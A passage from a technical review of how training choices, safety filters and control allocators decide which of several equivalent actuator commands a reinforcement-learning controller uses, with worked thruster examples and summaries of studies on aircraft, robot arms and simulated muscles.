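A proof about the filtered system therefore gives no information about the policy alone. In this example, the filter keeps the combined thrust at or below 60 kN whatever the policy does. Even a policy that always commands 100 kN from each thruster meets this limit, because the filter reduces the command to 30 kN each. If the filter fails, or uses a wrong estimate of the distance to the quay, the combined thrust is 200 kN.

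To learn about the policy itself, an engineer has to repeat the analysis without the filter. A proof for the unfiltered system also covers the filtered one if the policy never outputs an unsafe action in any state it can reach, because the filter then never intervenes. If the filter intervenes, it changes the ship's path, and each system needs its own proof.

Including a filter in the calculation can be easy or hard. The filter in this example subtracts

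$$\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{a_1+a_2-60}{2}\right)$$

from each command, and verifiers handle this function routinely because ReLU networks consist of similar ones. A general closest-point filter solves an optimisation problem at every step, and Li and colleagues' list of supported operations includes no such step. An engineer would have to replace it with an explicit formula or prove separate bounds on its output. If those bounds treat each command on its own, they again lose the connections between commands.

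## Training and design choices that settle which action is used

Controllers A and B both apply a net force of $2x_1$ to the two-thruster vessel, so any reward that depends only on the vessel's motion gives them the same return. The initial weights, the optimiser, any extra reward terms and the action format therefore determine which of the two a training run produces, whether or not the designers have considered their effect.

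### When equivalent actions earn the same reward

Many continuous-control algorithms adjust a policy using the slope of the critic, which is the rate at which the expected return changes with the action. If all actions in an equivalence class have the same expected return, this slope is zero along every null direction, so training moves the action along those directions only as a side effect of other changes.

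A linear example shows the consequence. Let the commands be

$$u_1=p_1x_1+q_1x_2,\qquad u_2=p_2x_1+q_2x_2,$$

and let gradient descent reduce the squared error between the net force and $2x_1$. Both commands count equally towards the force, so each training step changes $q_1$ and $q_2$ by the same amount. Their sum goes to zero, but their difference keeps its initial value. If all coefficients start at zero, the result is controller A. If $q_1$ starts at 5 and $q_2$ at −5, the result is controller B. From 0.1 and −0.3, they end at 0.2 and −0.2.

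Initial weights are usually small, so in this linear case the leftover dependence on $x_2$ would be small too. The outcome is harder to predict in a deep network because the commands share hidden layers, so a change that corrects the force can also shift the action along a null direction.

The optimiser also affects which action is used. On the vessel where $F=2u_1+u_2$, if the target force is $3x_1$ and all coefficients start at zero, plain gradient descent changes the first command's coefficient twice as fast as the second's and ends at $u=(1.2x_1,\,0.6x_1)$. Adam, a common optimiser that divides each step by the recent size of that parameter's gradient, changes both equally and ends at $(x_1,\,x_1)$. Both produce the same force, but the stronger thruster supplies more of it under gradient descent.

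### Effort penalties and the minimum-norm choice

An effort penalty breaks the tie. Every action of the two-thruster vessel with net force *F* has the form $(F/2+d,\ F/2-d)$, and the sum of its squared commands is

$$u_1^2+u_2^2=\frac{F^2}{2}+2d^2.$$

The penalty is smallest when *d* is zero, which means each thruster supplies half the force, as in controller A. Controller B has $d=5x_2$, which adds $50x_2^2$ to the penalty.

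The form of the penalty decides how much it settles. All three actions in the table have a net force of 2.

| Penalty | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | (6, −4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares | 2 | 4 | 52 |
| Sum of absolute values | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Sum of \|thrust\|^1.5, as for an ideal propeller's power | 2 | 2.8 | 22.7 |

A penalty on absolute values discourages the thrusters from pushing against each other, but it is the same for every split of a given total force in which they push the same way.

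Demir, Cunis and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Null-Space Exploitation in Pseudo-Inverse Control Allocation*, give the general formula for the setting that produces a required force or moment τ with the least weighted effort:

$$u=W^{-1}B^{\top}\bigl(BW^{-1}B^{\top}\bigr)^{-1}\tau .$$

The matrix *W* holds the weights. With equal weights, the two thrusters each get half of *F*. If the first thruster's effort is weighted four times as heavily as the second's, the first thruster gets 0.2*F* and the second gets 0.8*F*.

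This formula reduces effort without changing the force, whereas an effort penalty in the reward makes the force less accurate. Suppose a policy is penalised by $(F-F^*)^2$ for missing the ideal force $F^*$ and by $0.1\,(u_1^2+u_2^2)$ for effort. The force that minimises the total penalty is $F^*/1.05$, almost 5% too low. Penalising only the null part of the action, $(I-B^{+}B)a$, would avoid this error, but the designers would have to know *B*.

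### Smoothness terms

A smoothness term penalises changes in the commands from one step to the next. If $x_2$ changes by 0.1 between two steps, each of controller B's commands changes by 0.5, while controller A's commands stay the same. The term therefore discourages controller B as long as $x_2$ varies. It has no effect on a constant offset, so holding (6, −4) is penalised no more than holding (1, 1). It also penalises switching a swivelling thruster between 50 kN at +90 degrees and −50 kN at −90 degrees, so the setting in use depends on the previous one.

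Conditioning for action policy smoothness (CAPS) adds a second term, which compares the commands for slightly different states. Changing $x_2$ by δ changes controller B's commands by a squared distance of $50\delta^2$, so this term discourages dependence on $x_2$ even when $x_2$ is steady. It also discourages, less strongly, the dependence on $x_1$ that the vessel needs. *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (Li and van Kampen, 2025) omits this second term because it requires a batch of altered states at every update. The paper describes the penalty weight as a trade-off between smoothness and accuracy, and adjusts it during training according to how far the changes in command exceed the actuator's rate limit. It aims to prevent oscillation and actuator stress, and does not examine equivalent actions.

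### Entropy bonuses and the action redundancy score

An entropy bonus rewards a policy for acting randomly, which helps it explore. The bonus for an action with probability π(*a*|*s*) is −log π(*a*|*s*). Randomness within an equivalence class does not reduce the task reward, so the bonus favours an even spread over the class. If the two thrusters have equal limits, the centre of each class is (*F*/2, *F*/2), and the mean of an evenly spread policy is the minimum-norm action. This depends on the limits. The docking ship's opposed stern thrusters can each produce −70 to 100 kN, so the class with 10 kN at the bow has its centre at (15, 15, 10), while the minimum-norm action is (0, 0, 10).

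The entropy bonus favours effects that many actions can produce. If two thrusters each range from −1 to 1 and the policy picks commands uniformly, the net force exceeds 1 in magnitude only a quarter of the time, although such forces make up half of the possible range. Baram and colleagues give an example with three actions, where $a_0$ and $a_1$ lead to one state and $a_2$ leads to another. Choosing each action a third of the time maximises the entropy of the action, but leads to the first state two thirds of the time.

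Their *action redundancy score* $\eta^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the total probability that the policy gives to other actions with the same next state as *a*. They add it to the action's own probability in the bonus:

$$-\log\bigl(\pi(a|s)+\eta^{\pi}(s,a)\bigr).$$

When all three actions are equally likely, the bonus is −log(2/3) = 0.41 for $a_0$ and $a_1$, and −log(1/3) = 1.10 for $a_2$. Training therefore raises the probability of $a_2$ until both states are equally likely. It doesn't settle the choice between $a_0$ and $a_1$, which have the same effect, because probabilities of (¼, ¼, ½) and (½, 0, ½) are equally good.

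To estimate the bonus, Baram and colleagues use the model mentioned earlier, *q*, which infers the action from the transition. When next states are random, they use

$$\log\frac{q(a|s,s')}{\pi(a|s)},$$

which compares how likely the action is given the transition with how likely it was beforehand. In the three-action example, $q(a_0)$ is 1/2 after a transition to the first state, so the ratio is 1.5 and its logarithm is 0.41, the same as before. The full entropy of the next state contains another term for the machine's own randomness. They leave this out because it is difficult to estimate and because seeking out randomness is undesirable in a controller.

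One of the two tested algorithms adds the estimated ratio to the reward in soft actor-critic. The other, for discrete actions, records each observed transition under every action that is a plausible cause according to *q*, so the policy learns about the whole class from one attempt.

The clearest test was a grid of four rooms, with the start at the bottom right, the goal at the top left, and *n* copies of the action "right". With 35 copies, choosing uniformly among the 38 actions means moving right 92% of the time and left less than 3%. Ordinary soft actor-critic stopped reaching the goal as *n* grew, but the corrected version still reached it. In Atari games, Baram and colleagues mostly turned every sequence of two moves into a single action, and the second algorithm performed at least as well as its uncorrected counterpart.

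In simulated robots with continuous commands, the correction helped when the reward came only after the robot had covered a minimum distance, but made little difference when every step earned a reward. These results are weaker evidence about equivalent actions, because such robots often have few actions with exactly the same effect and the standard versions also penalise large commands.

### Multiplying the commands of a simulated arm

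Schumacher, Haeufle and colleagues (2022), in *DEP-RL*, created equivalent actions on purpose. They took a simulated arm with two joint torques and replaced each torque command with *n* commands, whose average drives the joint:

$$a_k=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat a_{i+n(k-1)},\qquad k=1,2.$$

Two actions are equivalent whenever they have the same two averages. With *n* = 300 there are 600 commands and 598 independent null directions, but the arm can still make only the same movements as before.

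Independent random noise explores this arm poorly because it mostly cancels when the commands are averaged. If the noise on each command has variance σ², the noise in the average of *n* commands has variance σ²/*n*. With 300 commands per joint, the noise in the torque has only 6% of the standard deviation of the noise on each command. Stronger noise on each command helps only until the commands reach their limits.

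Schumacher and colleagues compared several kinds of noise with differential extrinsic plasticity (DEP), a rule that strengthens connections between sensors and actuators whose movements have recently gone together. DEP quickly gets groups of actuators working together. Over 50 episodes of 1,000 steps each, only DEP moved the hand through the whole reachable area for every number of commands tested, even though the researchers had tuned the other methods separately for each case and had tuned DEP only once, on a different arm.

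They then trained policies to reach targets with a six-muscle arm whose commands they multiplied in the same way. The success rate of MPO, a standard algorithm, fell sharply as the number of commands grew. When DEP took over for short periods during training, the success rate changed little, even with 600 commands. On the original six muscles, the average success rate during training was 95% with DEP and 62% without.

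Exploration probably also influences which equivalent actions a policy uses, since the policy learns from the combinations it has tried. Schumacher and colleagues do not report which ones their trained policies used, but they note that all the exploration methods, once tuned, mostly produced commands near the limits, where saturation makes more actions equivalent. Their construction would be a good test for explanation methods because the classes of equivalent actions are known exactly. An experimenter could compare the attributions for 600 commands with those for the two averages.

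### Training with a safety filter

A safety filter also creates equivalent actions, and designers can choose how training treats it. Markgraf and colleagues compare two versions and prove that the best achievable return is the same in both. In the first, the filter is part of the environment, so the critic rates the policy's unfiltered output and learns about the filter only from data. In the second, the filter is the last layer of the policy, so the critic rates only safe actions and the training gradient passes through the filter.

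When the safety filter is treated as part of the environment, a perfect critic gives the same value to all policy outputs that the filter maps to the same action, so the policy gets no gradient for moving between them. In an illustration based on a quadrotor, the policy's output was still outside the safe set after 50 updates, and filtering it did not produce the best action. A critic with small errors may still give these outputs slightly different values, and the resulting gradient can help the policy leave the region where the true value is constant.

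In the policy version, the filter causes the loss of gradient regardless of the critic, because its derivative is a *rank-deficient Jacobian*, a matrix that turns some nonzero changes into zero. The earlier filter, which limits two stern thrusters to 60 kN together, turns an output of (50, 30) into (40, 20). Suppose the best action is (25, 15), and the return falls with the squared distance from it. The critic's gradient at (40, 20) then points along (−15, −5), towards less thrust. Multiplying it by the filter's derivative gives (−5, 5), which only shifts thrust from one side to the other. Training ends at an output of (45, 35), which the filter turns into (35, 25), so the total stays at 60 kN even though the best action totals 40 kN.

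Both versions have remedies based on the distance between the output and the safe action:

- In the environment version, designers subtract the squared-distance penalty described earlier from the reward. The critic then also accounts for future interventions.
- In the policy version, they can add the squared distance to the training loss at each step. This pushes unsafe outputs to the boundary of the safe set but no further.
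- Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic for the policy version. It predicts all future penalties from the unfiltered output, so its gradient bypasses the filter and can move the policy into the interior of the safe set.

These penalties also favour one member of each class, the safe action, where the distance is zero. If training makes the policy output only safe actions, an explanation of the output also explains the action that the machine executes.

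The experiments covered a pendulum, a quadrotor, a heat-and-electricity management task, and a point navigating around obstacles. For A2C, an algorithm with a stochastic policy whose critic evaluates only states, the two versions make identical updates and got the same results. For TD3, which has a deterministic policy, the environment version without remedies did clearly better on every task except the pendulum, where the policy version did slightly better. Several training runs of the policy version did not converge.

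Both remedies improved the policy version of TD3 on all four tasks. The second critic worked better on the pendulum, quadrotor and energy tasks, while the simple loss worked better on the obstacle task, where good actions lie close to the unsafe region. On every task, at least one of the two matched or outperformed the environment version with its penalty. These comparisons use the best of four penalty weights for each method, so gains might be smaller with less tuning. The policy version took 3 to 12 times as long to compute. For A2C, the remedies helped considerably on the pendulum and quadrotor tasks and slightly on the energy task, but slightly worsened results on the obstacle task.

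### A fixed allocator with a learned correction

Designers can avoid the ambiguity by changing what the policy outputs. A policy for the docking ship could output two forces and a turning moment, and a fixed allocator could convert these into the five thruster commands. Different outputs would then have different effects, as long as the thrusters could produce every requested force and moment. Ordinary attribution of the policy's output would then also be effect attribution.

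Demir and colleagues keep a fixed allocator for the required moments on an aircraft, but let a learned policy use the remaining freedom. Their rule is

$$u=B_W^{+}\,\tau+P\,u_{\text{pref}},\qquad P=I-B_W^{+}B,$$

where $B_W^{+}$ is the weighted minimum-effort formula above and $u_{\text{pref}}$ is the policy's output. The matrix *P* removes everything except the part along null directions. On the two-thruster vessel, a preference of (4, 0) becomes (2, −2), which adds no force. Controller B fits this form exactly, with a required force of $2x_1$ and a preference of $(5x_2,-5x_2)$, so the influence of $x_2$ would be confined to a component that cannot affect the force.

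The design was tested on a simulated commuter aircraft with four control surfaces and ten propellers with adjustable blades. These 14 commands control three moments, which leaves 11 null directions. The policy, trained with PPO to reduce drag, lowered the mean drag on a test mission by 9.1%, from 10,212 to 9,284 newtons. The aircraft's rotation was essentially the same with and without the policy. The fixed allocator alone moved the ailerons close to their limits, whereas the learned corrections kept them near zero and used the propellers to balance the aircraft.

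The result covers one simulated mission. The guarantee covers the moments in the linear model but not thrust or drag, which the correction is meant to change. It also fails if a limit cuts off part of the correction, as when a limit of 5 reduces controller B's command of 6. This could happen over time because the allocator adds each correction to the actuators' present positions, and Demir and colleagues warn that the corrections can accumulate and carry the actuators towards their limits. An actuator's position then depends on all past corrections, so an explanation based only on the current flight condition would be incomplete.

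### Adding the redundancy to the action

A robot arm with seven joints has one more than it needs to place its gripper at a given position and orientation. Designers usually let the policy command either the joints or the gripper's pose. If the policy commands the pose, a fixed solver calculates the joint positions, so the policy has no control over where the elbow goes.

In *Redundancy-aware Action Spaces for Robot Learning* (2024), Mazzaglia, Backshall and colleagues keep the gripper's pose as the main part of the action and add one command for the arm's remaining degree of freedom. In one version, this command sets the elbow's angle around the line from shoulder to wrist. In the other, ERJ, it sets the position of one joint, usually the base joint, and a solver calculates the other six.

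In simulation, policies trained with ERJ did much better overall than those trained with joint or gripper commands on six tasks in which the position of the whole arm matters. On eight tasks in which it mostly doesn't, ERJ did about as well as gripper commands, while joint commands led to slower learning. On a real arm, policies were trained to imitate human demonstrations, and each was tested ten times per task.

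| Task | Joint commands | Gripper pose only | ERJ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a cup inside a cabinet | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Take the cup out, starting inside | 90% | 40% | 80% |
| Both in sequence | 90% | 0% | 90% |
| Retrieve a toy bear from among objects | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Press a button with the elbow | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The failures with gripper commands show the risk of defining the effect too narrowly. Two joint settings with the same gripper pose are equivalent in open space, but not if one makes the elbow hit the cabinet.

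The separation also has drawbacks. Some actions are impossible because no joint setting satisfies both parts, which happened often in early training with the elbow angle. ERJ also requires choosing which joint to separate. The base joint worked best overall, another joint was faster on one task, and choosing any of the three hinge-like joints made performance collapse. Some equivalent actions also remain, because the action gives the gripper's orientation as a quaternion, a set of four numbers, and reversing all four signs gives the same orientation.

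### Readable effect maps

All these designs need an effect map, which an engineer can check more easily if it is a short formula. In their study of effectiveness learning, Demir and colleagues fitted such a formula to simulated flights of a fighter aircraft. They started with a library of candidate terms from flight mechanics and used a regression method that sets most coefficients to zero. The data came from 100 ten-second flights, and the final coefficients are averages over 50 fitted models. They chose a 38-term version to balance accuracy and size.

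Seven of the formula's coefficients were compared with values calculated from the aircraft's mass distribution to test whether the formula reflected the physics. Most agreed to within about 1%. In one pair, the fitted and calculated values have opposite signs in the published comparison, but the paper's equations give the same sign as the fitted value, so the discrepancy is probably a misprint. The seven coefficients describe how rotation about one axis affects rotation about another. None describes a control surface, so this agreement doesn't confirm the part of the formula that determines which actions are equivalent.

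The allocator uses the formula to search for commands that produce the required rotation, with an effort penalty that favours small commands. The search starts from the actuators' current positions and stops once the predicted rotation is close enough to the target. Two searches for the same rotation can therefore end at different settings if they start from different positions, even with the penalty.

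### The costs of fixing the choice

A fixed rule gives up some of the freedom that spare actuators provide. The 9.1% reduction in drag came from freedom that the fixed allocator had left unused, and the gripper-only policies failed because the solver chose the wrong elbow position for the task. An allocator that always splits the force equally, as controller A does, also can't compensate when one thruster fails, so it delivers only half the force. Updating *B* makes the minimum-effort formula send the whole demand to the working thruster, but the fault must be detected first. Demir and colleagues' readable model includes a procedure that compares predicted with measured rotation and refits the coefficients when the two diverge.

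Errors in the effect map can change the force on the vessel even without a fault. Suppose the second thruster delivers only 80% of its commanded force. An equal split then gives 90% of the required force, and a correction of (5, −5), which should have no effect, adds a force of 1. An input that influences only the correction now moves the vessel, which the design was meant to prevent.

Using a separate allocator also means that the policy alone can't fully explain the commands. For example, if the starboard thruster is working harder than the port one, the reason depends on both the force the policy requested and the allocator's weights. For a linear rule with fixed weights, the attributions for the commands are $B_W^{+}$ times those for the force. For an allocator that searches for a solution within limits, the explanation also has to include the limits it reached and the position it started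 from.

The evidence for these designs is about performance, measured by return, drag, success rates and computing time. Demir and colleagues present both of their aircraft designs as more interpretable than a neural network that allocates commands directly, but they do not test explanations of the controllers. None of the studies of training methods and action formats described here measured the quality of explanations before and after the change. It follows from the definitions that the attributions of a policy that outputs forces do not depend on the allocation, but it is not known whether people would understand such a controller better.
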